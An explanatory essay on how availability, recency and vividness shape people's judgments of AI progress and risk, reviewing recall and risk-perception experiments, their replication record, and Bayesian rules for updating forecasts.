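# Availability, Recency and Vividness in Judgments of AI Risk and Progress

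## What availability, recency and vividness mean

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they rarely count first. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic (a heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one). It affects judgments about crime, illness and floods, as well as artificial intelligence, where the examples that come to mind most easily are striking model releases, filmed demonstrations, news of incidents and scenes from films.

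Suppose a pollster asks a bookkeeper how soon AI will be able to do her whole job. A company has released a new model that week, and two colleagues have sent her a video of it reconciling a year of accounts in a minute. She answers three years. The pollster asks again four months later, in a month with no release that made headlines, and she answers ten. Ten might be a fair revision if she had tried the model in between and watched it botch an invoice, but she didn't. The video is as good or bad as evidence as it was four months earlier, but she now takes longer to think of it.

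Few forecasters keep records that would let anyone check whether striking events sway their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, do. Their past estimates appear in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each estimate is a median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work) will exist. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, a period that included the release of GPT-4, then moved later over the following year, to December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024. He writes that he forgets exactly why, but guesses that progress was faster than he had expected, "e.g. GPT-4". So a striking release doesn't change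 every forecaster's estimate, and even a careful forecaster may not remember exactly why his estimate changed.

### Three terms that people run together

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave the heuristic its name and its definition: a person uses it when she estimates how frequent or probable something is from the ease with which instances come to mind. She need not retrieve any instances. A sense of how hard retrieval would be is enough, much as one can tell that a puzzle is difficult without solving it. (That feeling of ease is a different thing from the examples a person actually retrieves, and later experimenters pulled the two apart.)

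The recency effect is the habit of giving the latest events more weight than older ones that are equally good evidence. New evidence is sometimes better, and giving it more weight for that reason is not a recency effect. Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture an item is, regardless of how much it proves.

Availability, recency and vividness often occur together, as in the bookkeeper's video, but one can occur without the others. Most people asked to name a chatbot will say ChatGPT at once. The name is highly available because they have heard it hundreds of times, though it is neither recent nor vivid.

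A recent figure can lead a forecaster to neglect older ones even when it isn't vivid. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of that length at about 135 days in 2025, against about 210 days historically. A forecaster who extends the 2025 pace expects task length to grow about 6.5-fold in a year, while one who extends the historical pace expects about 3.3-fold growth. Whether the first forecaster is making a mistake depends on whether 2025 is a better guide to the future than earlier years. Redwood Research thought the data fitted a one-time bump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with progress since then closer to the old average.

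Tversky and Kahneman used a film to illustrate vividness. Many readers, they wrote, must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they had watched a film that portrayed one, though the film is fiction and contains no information about missile safeguards. They described the rise as temporary. An item can be very vivid when someone first sees it and still fail to come to mind a year later.

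### Why the shortcut usually works

Frequent things are generally easier to recall than rare ones because repetition strengthens associations in memory. People using the availability heuristic reason in reverse and judge how frequent something is from how strong the association is. People are also good at estimating their own recall. In one of the ten studies in the 1973 paper, 28 people saw categories such as flowers or Russian novelists and had seven seconds to estimate how many members they could list in two minutes. For other categories, they listed the members instead. Across sixteen categories, the average estimates and the average numbers listed correlated at 0.93. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, called heuristics of this kind "highly economical and usually effective" but added that they produce predictable biases.

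The biases arise because the events a person learns about may not be representative of those that occur, and the events she later remembers may not be representative of those she learned about.

Judgments about causes of death are the standard example of availability. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which participants thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide was twice as frequent. They also thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, which in fact caused about sixteen times as many. The obvious hypothesis is that people talk about murders more than suicides. If so, even someone who remembered everything she had heard would get the answer wrong.

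In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names, every participant heard the whole sample, so an incomplete sample could not explain their errors. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men; others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group then wrote down all the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another group judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people chose the sex with the more famous names, which was always the smaller group. The two results are closely parallel, but because different people did the recalling and the judging, the experiment doesn't show that individuals based their judgments on the names they remembered.

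In the better-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, excluding words of fewer than three letters. All five are more common in third position, K by about two to one. Yet 105 of the 152 favoured first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it appears first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. They made this error because it is far easier to search memory for words by their first letter than by their third.

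This result has not aged as well as its fame suggests. Most English consonants, 12 of 20, really are more common in first position, and all five test letters came from the minority that are not. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, ran three studies in German with thirteen letters, vowels included, comparing first position with second. When they asked a separate group to produce words against the clock, no letter yielded more words with the letter second than with it first, so recall was skewed just as Tversky and Kahneman had supposed. Judgments of frequency were not skewed in that way. They followed the true order of the letters, squeezed towards the middle, and a simple formula described them well:

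estimate = actual − 0.7 × (actual − 50%)

For instance, G is the first letter in 98.9% of the German words that have it in first or second place, and the formula predicts an estimate of about 65%. The same formula predicts that people will overestimate rare things and underestimate common ones, even without a memorable example. An overestimate of a small risk therefore does not prove that availability caused it.

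The letter study has also been repeated in English. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists a 2016 replication and marks it successful based on participants' ratio estimates. However, only 52% of participants (1,612 of 3,088) favoured the first position for most letters, compared with 69% in 1973. The LessWrong essay *Availability heuristic considered ambiguous* describes a 1995 experiment by Wänke and colleagues in which people who had listed ten words beginning with T and ten with T in third place judged the first kind to be much more frequent. The letter bias looks real for some letters and small or absent for others. The famous-names result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the choice of letters.

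Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested that their participants succeeded because readers see letters in roughly their true proportions every day for years. People don't see the successes and failures of AI systems that way. Companies choose which demonstrations to publish, newsrooms choose which incidents to cover, and readers remember the two or three items that struck them. Only the user sees an ordinary session in which a chatbot drafts a routine business letter, adequately or inadequately, though there are thousands of such sessions.

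Availability misleads people more when they search memory by outcome. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a clinician wondering whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. He thinks back over the suicidal patients he has known, and nearly all of them were severely depressed, so the danger seems high. But he needs to know what share of depressed patients attempt suicide, and the many who never did are harder to remember. Someone who judges how dangerous AI agents are by recalling incidents in the news is searching memory in the same way.

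### Progress and risk

These errors can affect judgments about both AI progress and AI risk. Judgments about progress concern what AI systems can do and when they will be able to do more. Judgments about risk concern how probable some harm is. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median, is called a timeline.

Judgments of AI risk and AI progress are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Half of the survey's questions were about effects in the world, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, humans losing control of AI, company revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI describes the respondents as people with fairly short timelines who also see a high risk of catastrophe. The two beliefs evidently occur together in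 that group, but neither implies the other. Someone can expect very capable systems within three years and think they will be manageable, or expect them in thirty years and dread them. A new model's score on a mathematics test is direct evidence about progress, but estimating the probability of disaster also requires premises about who will use the model and what it will do without supervision, which a striking release does not supply.

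Judgments of AI risk and AI progress both lack a long record of frequencies to check them against. An insurer can estimate the rate of house fires from decades of claims. Measurements of AI ability cover only a few years, and no machine has reached general human-level ability, the milestone that timelines are mostly about. Some AI harms have occurred, but counting of them began only recently, and the catastrophes people fear most have no precedent.

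Tversky and Kahneman closed their paper with events that are essentially unique, such as a particular recession or a particular couple's divorce, whose probability no tally can give. To judge such an event, they wrote, people either search memory for similar cases or try to build a story that leads from the present to the outcome, and they take the ease of building the story as a clue to how likely the outcome is. A single compelling story makes the event seem probable, and if no reasonable story comes to mind, people treat the event as impossible or nearly so. The stories tend to be simple, with only the obvious things changing, and a good one makes it harder to think of others. Experts and the public mostly reason about advanced AI this way because they have little else to go on.

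### Hype, exaggerated fear, neglect

The same mechanism can lead to hype, exaggerated fear or neglect. Relative to the evidence, hype overestimates AI's abilities or pace of progress, and exaggerated fear overestimates its harms. Neglect means giving too little weight to a development or danger when no example of it comes to mind.

Tversky and Kahneman write near the end of their paper that people dwell on outcomes they badly want, such as winning a sweepstake, and on outcomes they dread, such as a plane crash. Dwelling on an outcome makes it more available, so it can seem likelier than it is. To illustrate neglect, they cite Robert Kates's 1962 study of people who managed land on flood plains. Kates called these managers "prisoners of their experience" because the floods they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about.

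People can neglect progress as well. In another of the 1973 studies, people had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently worked out the first few steps and extrapolated, a method that greatly underestimates compounding growth. Somebody who judges AI's future from the last couple of models could underestimate it in the same way.

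Experiments on letters and names can't show which of these errors is most common in judgments about AI, or who makes it. AI releases may inflate expectations for a few weeks and do no lasting damage, or frightening stories may inflate fear of one danger and leave people indifferent to a duller but larger one. One person could easily make all three errors.

A large reaction is not necessarily an error. The bookkeeper's two answers can't both be right, but the excited one may have been the better one. In July 2022 Lifland moved his median forecast for general AI from 2060 to 2050 because he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" AI results on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. A forecaster who didn't react to the same results would have looked calmer but could well have been more wrong. How far a surprising result should move a forecast depends on how much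 more probable the result was if progress is fast than if progress is slow. The strength of the feeling it leaves is a poor guide to that.

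## What the recall experiments show

Someone who finds it easy to think of examples usually thinks of more of them. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names therefore couldn't show whether the people who misjudged the lists went by how many names they could retrieve or by how easily the names came.

Someone who spends an evening collecting cases of AI causing harm should end it more worried if she judges by the cases themselves. But she could end it less worried if she judges by how easily they come to her, because the first few come quickly and the rest take effort.

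### Six examples or twelve

*Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless, Strack and colleagues, 1991) used a task for which the two explanations predict opposite results. Participants wrote down either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour, then rated how assertive they were. Most people can easily think of six examples but struggle to think of twelve, though anyone who manages twelve has twice as much evidence of being assertive. If people judge by the examples they retrieve, the group asked for twelve should have rated itself more assertive than the other group, but it rated itself less assertive. Schwarz and colleagues proposed that people who struggled to find examples inferred from the effort that they couldn't be very assertive.

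That inference makes sense only if the difficulty comes from the person's own memory. In a further experiment, Schwarz and colleagues played music during the recall task and gave some participants reason to blame it for any difficulty, a technique psychologists call misattribution. People who blame the music learn nothing about their character from finding the task hard, so the effect should disappear for them and remain for everyone else. The ratings followed this pattern, which is difficult to explain if people judge themselves only by the examples they recall.

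### How large the effect is

Other researchers used the task to study judgments about health, politics and shopping. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) covers 142 papers that used it, containing 263 studies and 582 effect sizes. The most relevant 298 come from conditions meant to reproduce the original result, in which people judged the same thing they had just recalled examples of. In these conditions, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgment was 0.253 in the direction that felt ease predicts, a gap of about half a standard deviation between the groups. In conditions where researchers expected the effect to shrink or reverse, the average was −0.178. One change that reversed the effect was giving people something else to blame for their difficulty.

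For 143 of the 298 effect sizes, the researchers had also asked participants how easy the recall felt. This allowed Weingarten and Hutchinson to estimate how much of the effect passes through the feeling. Call the number of examples requested X, the reported ease M and the final judgment Y, and write r for the correlation between any two of them. Then:

total effect = a × b + c′

a = r(XM)

b = (r(MY) − r(XY) × r(XM)) / (1 − r(XM)²)

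c′ = (r(XY) − r(MY) × r(XM)) / (1 − r(XM)²)

Here a is how strongly the request changes felt ease, b is how strongly felt ease is associated with the judgment among people who received the same request, and c′ is the request's effect on the judgment by any other route. The effect through felt ease, a × b, averaged 0.114, and c′ averaged 0.105. Felt ease therefore accounts for roughly half the total effect, provided that it causes the judgment, which is an assumption of the formulas that they cannot establish.

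Nobody has a settled explanation for the other half. It can't come from the number of examples, because more examples should push the judgment the opposite way. People searching for a twelfth example may think of counterexamples, or people who find the task easy may trust their examples more. Under the ease account, a wider gap between "few" and "many" should also produce a larger effect, because finding twenty examples should feel harder than finding ten. But Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the size of the gap made little difference.

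Weingarten and Hutchinson also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print experiments that worked and of researchers to shelve the rest. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it shows a large effect, so when failures go unpublished, the small studies in print show larger effects than the big ones. One correction, called trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back. It added 88 and lowered the correlation to 0.159. Another fits a line relating each study's effect to its margin of error and uses it to predict the effect in a study with no error. That gave 0.104, or 0.193 in a variant that uses the square of the error. Following the usual rule for choosing between these two, they preferred 0.193. They concluded that the effect was real but that bias had inflated it by a quarter to a third.

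### The objection and the failed replications

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, rejects even the corrected figures. He reran the line-drawing method, giving larger studies more weight, and the estimate fell from 0.115 to 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to 0.052. The original estimate had depended on seven data points from samples of fewer than ten people. Six of those came from one dissertation experiment with 198 children, which Weingarten and Hutchinson had entered as separate groups of seven to nine children each.

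Schimmack then collected a new set of published studies and took one key test from each. The average effect was 0.340 before he corrected for bias and 0.020 afterwards. Of the 128 studies he examined, 83% reported a significant result, but he estimated from the spread of their test statistics that only 8% would have if researchers had published every test they ran. He is equally critical of the 1991 experiments. The first had 36 participants and narrowly missed significance. In the music experiment, the two comparisons where the effect should have appeared each had 20 people, and neither was significant on its own.

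New experiments with large samples are easier to interpret than a dispute about how to correct old ones. Schimmack reports that Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated twelve experiments with a large, nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. That replication had 1,325 participants. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated the study with 661 people and also failed to replicate it. The test statistics convert to correlations of about 0.03 for Yeager and colleagues and 0.05 for Groncki and colleagues. A sample of 661 would almost certainly have been large enough to detect a correlation of 0.19.

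Groncki and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 343, 350 and 312 participants, to test whether eyewitnesses become less confident when they have to list many reasons for an identification or many instances of a strong memory. The longer lists didn't lower their confidence. In three of the four experiments, participants found the longer list harder, as intended, but their ratings still didn't change. So the task can feel difficult without that feeling affecting the judgment.

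Schimmack's conclusion that ease of retrieval is a theory without credible evidence is somewhat too strong. His reweighted estimate depends heavily on a few very large samples, as he acknowledges, and the failed assertiveness study is among them, so the two lines of evidence overlap. Assertiveness may also be a poor test, because people have had a lifetime to form an opinion of their own character, and a few minutes of list-writing may not shift it. Schimmack picks out a few sets of experiments with stronger results, on subjects where people have less to go on. In one, by Ofir and colleagues (2008), people who recalled a few cheap products at a shop rated the shop as less expensive than people who recalled many. Most people's opinion of AI risk is probably more like their opinion of an unfamiliar shop than their opinion of themselves. Felt ease could still have a small effect on judgments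 of AI risk, but the average of 0.253 is no longer a sensible guess at its size.

### Counting deaths

Another line of research began with a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, which found that people think homicide kills more often than suicide. Some participants saw pairs of causes of death, chose the more likely one and estimated how many times more likely it was. Others estimated the yearly number of deaths from each of 41 causes.

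Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases. People overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as stroke and diabetes. They also gave very different estimates for pairs of causes with the same true ratio of deaths. Motor vehicle accidents killed about 1.5 times as many people as diabetes, but the average student estimated the ratio at about 350. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed both biases to availability, arguing that people recall about as many cases of a rare cause as of a common one, and recall dramatic deaths more easily than quiet ones.

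This explanation went untested for a long time. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, complained that researchers had invoked availability after the fact and had never derived predictions from it that could turn out wrong. They wrote down four procedures a person might use to decide which of two causes kills more people:

- **Recall.** She goes through her family, friends and acquaintances, counts the deaths she knows of from each cause, and picks the cause with more.
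- **Fluency.** She picks the cause that comes to mind more readily, without retrieving any cases. This is the felt-ease account.
- **Regressed frequency.** She has picked up a roughly accurate sense of how common each cause is, from obituaries, news and conversation, but noise in memory pulls every figure towards the average. Hertwig and colleagues set the pull at 10%, so that estimate = actual − 0.1 × (actual − average), a much weaker pull than Sedlmeier and colleagues found for letters.
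- **Risk category.** She doesn't know the particular figure and uses the average for that kind of risk. In Germany, where the experiments took place, a disease on the list killed 4,835 people a year on average, an accident 860 and a natural hazard 25.

Hertwig and colleagues then used each procedure to predict what share of participants would choose each cause. For recall, the predicted share choosing cause A is the number of A cases recalled divided by the number of A and B cases recalled. If a group remembers 30 deaths from A and 10 from B, 75% should choose A. For fluency, they used the number of times German newspapers had mentioned each cause, assuming that phrases printed more often come to mind more easily. "Died from breast cancer", for example, appeared 3,302 times.

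In their first experiment, 110 students judged which of two cancers, or which of two infectious diseases, was the more common cause of death. Recall and regressed frequency predicted the choices best overall, though newspaper mentions also predicted them well for cancers. The category procedure failed because it implies that people can only guess when both risks belong to the same category, but the students chose the more common cancer 68% of the time and the more common infection 81% of the time.

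In a second experiment, Hertwig and colleagues tested fluency again by timing how quickly each of 80 students recognised the names of diseases and predicting that the student would choose whichever name they recognised faster. For cancers, recall predicted 78% of individual choices correctly, fluency 70% and regressed frequency 63%. For infections, recall and regressed frequency each predicted about 62% correctly and fluency 57%. Across both experiments, they counted 14 comparisons between the procedures. Recall and regressed frequency each won five and tied in another, and fluency won three. Newspaper counts and reaction times measure the feeling of ease only indirectly, so these results are evidence against the felt-ease account but do not refute it.

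In the second experiment, recall could predict a choice in only 24% of pairs, because most students knew nobody with either disease or knew equal numbers with each.

Recall and regressed frequency are hard to separate because the deaths a person knows about tend to follow the real death rates. When Hertwig and colleagues asked 40 people to list deaths among their acquaintances, the number listed for each cause correlated at 0.77 with the true number of deaths. This contradicts Lichtenstein and colleagues' assumption that recall is nearly unrelated to frequency. The deaths among a person's acquaintances are a small sample, but news editors did not select them.

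### Dread

People may also judge a risk by how good or bad the thing feels, which is called the affect heuristic. If they like it, they judge its risks to be low and its benefits high, and if they dislike it, they do the reverse. *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Italy* reports that beliefs about whether nuclear power is good or bad are the best predictor of the risks and benefits people see in it. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested the idea by putting people under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. As they had expected, the tendency to see high risk and low benefit together grew stronger.

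People who call AI both safe and useful, or both dangerous and useless, may be basing both judgments on a single feeling about it. A technology can easily be both very useful and very dangerous.

*How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) compared how well recall and affect predict people's judgments of risk. In the first study, 33 students in Basel compared 24 types of cancer. They reported how many deaths from each they knew of and rated each on twelve qualities connected with dread, such as whether it is certain to be fatal. Recall predicted 74.0% of their choices about which cancer kills more people, while dread predicted 54.4%, little better than chance. In a second study, with 85 students and the 41 causes of death from the 1978 study, recall predicted 81.5% of choices and dread 76.7%.

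The result changed with the question. Recall and dread predicted answers about equally well when Pachur and colleagues asked how much public money the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cause, and when they asked which cause carried the higher risk of dying. So the wording of a poll about AI could affect which process people use. People might count the cases they remember when asked "How many people did AI systems injure last year?" but rely more on dread when asked "How dangerous is AI?"

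Pachur and colleagues also asked people for cases they remembered from news, films and novels. Adding these made the predictions worse. Some causes were exceptions. Asthma killed more than twice as many people in Switzerland as homicide, but the students, who remembered plenty of homicides from the media and no asthma deaths, gave the two the same median estimate. Over the whole list, though, knowing someone who had died mattered far more than having read about it.

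These studies only observed what people remembered, so recall and estimates might be linked merely because both follow the true death rates. Pachur and colleagues checked this by holding the true rates constant, and the correlation remained at about 0.5 in both studies. This favours recall over a plain mental tally as the explanation for people's estimates. The participants were mostly young women (30 of the 33 in the first study) who had known few people who died, and an older group might rely on recall more.

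Many people may use recall and feeling together. In the second study, the procedure that fitted the most participants (35%) was to count known cases first and fall back on dread when counting did not settle the judgment. A blend of the two fitted another 32%.

### Asking for more cases

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, manipulated recall instead of only observing it. He showed eleven causes of death to 143 Americans recruited online. For each cause, a computer randomly chose whether to ask the participant to recall two or eight people in their own circle who had died of it, and whether to show an unpleasant picture, such as one of a car crash. The participant then estimated how many Americans die of that cause each year.

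This is like the assertiveness experiment, but with deaths in place of assertive acts, so the felt-ease account predicts a lower estimate after a request for eight cases than after a request for two. Efendić found a higher one, with a median of 30,000 deaths after the request for eight and 25,000 after the request for two. Participants asked for eight cases also wanted to spend more public money to prevent a death. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer.

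The experiment is weaker evidence for recall than it looks. In 62.5% of answers the participant couldn't name anybody who had died of the cause, and among those answers neither the request nor the picture made a significant difference. Efendić didn't ask how hard the recall felt. He also meant the request for eight to hint that there might be eight cases to find, so the number itself could have raised the estimates without any extra memories. The experiment didn't test affect fairly either, because the pictures shifted people's reported feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale. Efendić found some sign that recalling more deaths made people feel worse and that feeling worse raised their estimates, but the interval for that indirect effect barely excluded zero.

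### Two cases of AI harm or ten

Suppose a researcher asks one group of people for two cases of AI causing serious harm and another group for ten, and then asks everybody how many people AI will seriously harm in the coming year. This is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone has reported. A participant in the first group thinks of a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and a fraud carried out with a cloned voice, and stops there. A participant in the second group writes down the same two, adds two more after some thought, and gives up. The accounts predict different things about the second participant:

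| Account | What she goes by | Her estimate, compared with the first participant's |
|---|---|---|
| Felt ease | How hard it was to get past four cases | Lower |
| Number of cases recalled | Four cases, where the other participant has two | Higher |
| Recall from her own circle | People she knows whom AI has seriously harmed, probably none | The same |
| Regressed frequency | Her rough sense of how common such harms are | The same |
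| Affect | How good or bad AI feels to her | The same, unless listing harms has made it feel worse |

A higher estimate from the second group would be inconclusive, because asking for ten cases may suggest that at least ten exist. The researcher would need to record how many cases each person wrote down and how hard it felt to think of them. She could also give a third group lists written by other people, so that they had the cases without the effort of recalling them.

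The experiments on causes of death are an imperfect guide to AI. Nearly everyone has known someone who died of cancer or a heart attack, but few people know anyone whom an AI system has seriously harmed, partly because undramatic AI harms seldom produce a case that anyone would recognise. People can therefore seldom use the procedure that best predicted the students' judgments. Someone who can't recall a case might rely on her feelings about AI, as many of Pachur and colleagues' participants apparently did with unfamiliar risks, or she might use cases from the news or imagine one. Pachur and colleagues found that news cases added little, but they were studying risks for which people often had better information to draw on. Their result therefore doesn't show that coverage of AI incidents has no effect on how dangerous people think AI is.

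The evidence suggests that judgments depend more on what people recall than on how easily they recall it. The deaths people remember from their own circle predict their estimates even when researchers hold the true death rates constant, and in the one experiment that asked people for more cases, their estimates rose. This evidence is modest, since most of it comes from students and the effect in Efendić's experiment was small, but it is consistent across three sets of studies. Many more published experiments support felt ease, but most are small, and the effect failed to appear in the two largest direct tests. A rough tally pulled towards the average predicts some judgments about as well as either explanation, so those judgments need neither. When someone judges AI, the number and kind of cases she has come across probably matter more than how easily they come to mind.

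## How far a striking release should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change that a striking release justifies. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

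### What one release is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to short timelines, meaning that AI will match people at nearly all mental work within five years. Her odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A company then releases a model that makes headlines. She judges that a release this good had a probability of 0.9 if timelines are short and 0.7 if they are long, since AI would have kept improving either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, about 1.29, so her odds rise to 0.32 and her forecast to about 24%. If the release had been twice as probable under short timelines as under long ones, her odds would have risen to 0.5 and her forecast to 33%.

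The first change is small because she mostly expected the release. She should have given it a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. Seeing an event can multiply the probability of a claim by at most one divided by the event's prior probability, so an event she thought 74% likely could raise her forecast from 20% to at most 27%. An event she thought 25% likely could have raised it to as much as 80%. But a surprising detail shouldn't move her forecast if it is equally likely whether timelines are short or long, as would be the case if the company had released the model on a Sunday.

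The vividness of a release shouldn't affect how far it moves a forecast. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes opening a paper about 25 AI agents that lived in a small simulated town and hosted a Valentine's Day party. He felt his gut move towards the idea that he himself lives in a simulation. A friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so he concluded that his gut reaction had been an avoidable mistake.

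In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Scott Alexander writes that he already allows for a successful nuclear attack by terrorists once every century or two. If one destroyed a major city tomorrow, he would like to believe that he wouldn't change any of his beliefs. That is nearly right if he considers only two rates possible, once a century and once every two centuries. If he gives them equal weight, an attack this year raises the weight on the higher rate from 50% to 67%, and the expected yearly chance of an attack from 0.75% to 0.83%. But if he had also given a 5% chance to a rate of once a decade, a single attack would raise that chance to about 41%. So his approach suits dangers whose frequency people know fairly well, and nobody knows the frequency of serious AI accidents that well.

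Small changes also add up. Four releases with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 each would take the forecaster from 20% to 41% if each is still that informative once she knows about the others. Usually it won't be. If a rival company matches the first model a month later using the same methods, she learns much less from the second release than from the first.

### Alarm that people can see coming

Before the release, the forecaster can work out which way her forecast will probably move. She has a 74% chance of seeing the release and raising her forecast 4.3 points, to 24.3%, and a 26% chance of seeing no release and lowering it 12.3 points, to 7.7%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is the 20% she holds now. Every coherent forecaster's current forecast equals the average of her possible future forecasts, because if she expected a higher average, she would already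 have reason to raise her forecast.

Carlsmith thinks that many people break this rule when they think about AI risk. They give a low probability to catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), then become much more worried when a better model comes out, even though they expected better models. He asks readers to imagine someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she answers 10% because nothing around her feels alarming yet, she is ignoring how she expects to react later.

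The inconsistency could cost her money. Suppose that, before GPT-6 is released, she thinks the chance of catastrophe would be only 20% if it turned out to be scary-smart. She should then be glad to agree that, if such a model appears, she will sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30. When the model appears, she gets scared and raises her estimate to 50%, so she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

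Carlsmith found the same fault in his own work. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant advanced systems by then at 65%. These estimates implied that if the systems were built, he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome. He didn't expect to feel that confident when faced with machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

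The rule also limits how likely a person can think a large rise in her own forecast is. She should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 1% had a greater than one-in-ten chance of reaching 10%, the average of her possible future forecasts would be above 1%. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million, a figure that Carlsmith takes from the sceptic David Thorstad, must be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence will ever bring her to 0.2%.

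Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with an exception for people who expect to become slightly more worried. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. They are 80% sure that they will see no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is probable and catastrophe improbable may be in the same position, and can expect to grow more worried as advanced AI becomes certain. But the missing sign only justifies raising the passengers' estimate by two percentage points, so it can't explain a jump to 50%.

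The later alarm may be the mistake, however. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash likely once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't raise her estimate now. Carlsmith accepts this. He calls the matter a judgment call and says that he usually trusts his future self, who will have more data. He also notes that people are sometimes less frightened up close than they expected, and he thinks they should learn from that too. If a person expects a demonstration and expects it to alarm her, either her present estimate is too low or her later one will be too high, and the rule alone doesn't determine which. To decide, she has to ask what she will learn from the demonstration that she doesn't know now.

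Another objection, in a comment on *Predictable updating about AI risk* on the discussion site LessWrong, disputed that people who followed the field could have seen recent progress coming. From about 2018, some had reasoned from OpenAI's claim that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so they expected the growth to stop and progress to stall unless general AI arrived first. In fact the doubling time was roughly six to ten months. If this objection is right, the later models were partly a real surprise, and some of the alarm was justified.

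The economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson have studied financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts seem to shift in a predictable direction. Rational forecasters' revisions can follow this pattern when the thing they are forecasting drifts slowly and they have to learn about the drift as they go. Each revision makes sense at the time, and the pattern becomes obvious only afterwards. A forecaster whose timelines have shortened five times in a row hasn't necessarily broken the rule that she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. But she should ask whether she expects them to shorten again.

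Carlsmith warns against taking the rule too seriously. Someone whose old estimate was careless should correct it at once, even if she should earlier have thought it almost impossible that she would reach the new one. Very small probabilities are especially unreliable, because people pressed for a number often say whatever comes to mind.

### A test for too much movement

Carlsmith reports that his worry swings from day to day without much new evidence. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only some of the relevant considerations in mind at once, and that different ones are salient on different days. This is close to what the availability heuristic predicts. A LessWrong reader calculated that a coherent forecaster would have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

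Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a general test. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the forecast p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. Augenblick and Rabin proved that for a coherent forecaster, whatever kind of evidence she receives:

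expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof takes a few lines. If a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and her possible values of q average p, so the right-hand side averages zero. This holds for each step and therefore for the whole series. When the right-hand side is positive on average, her forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%.

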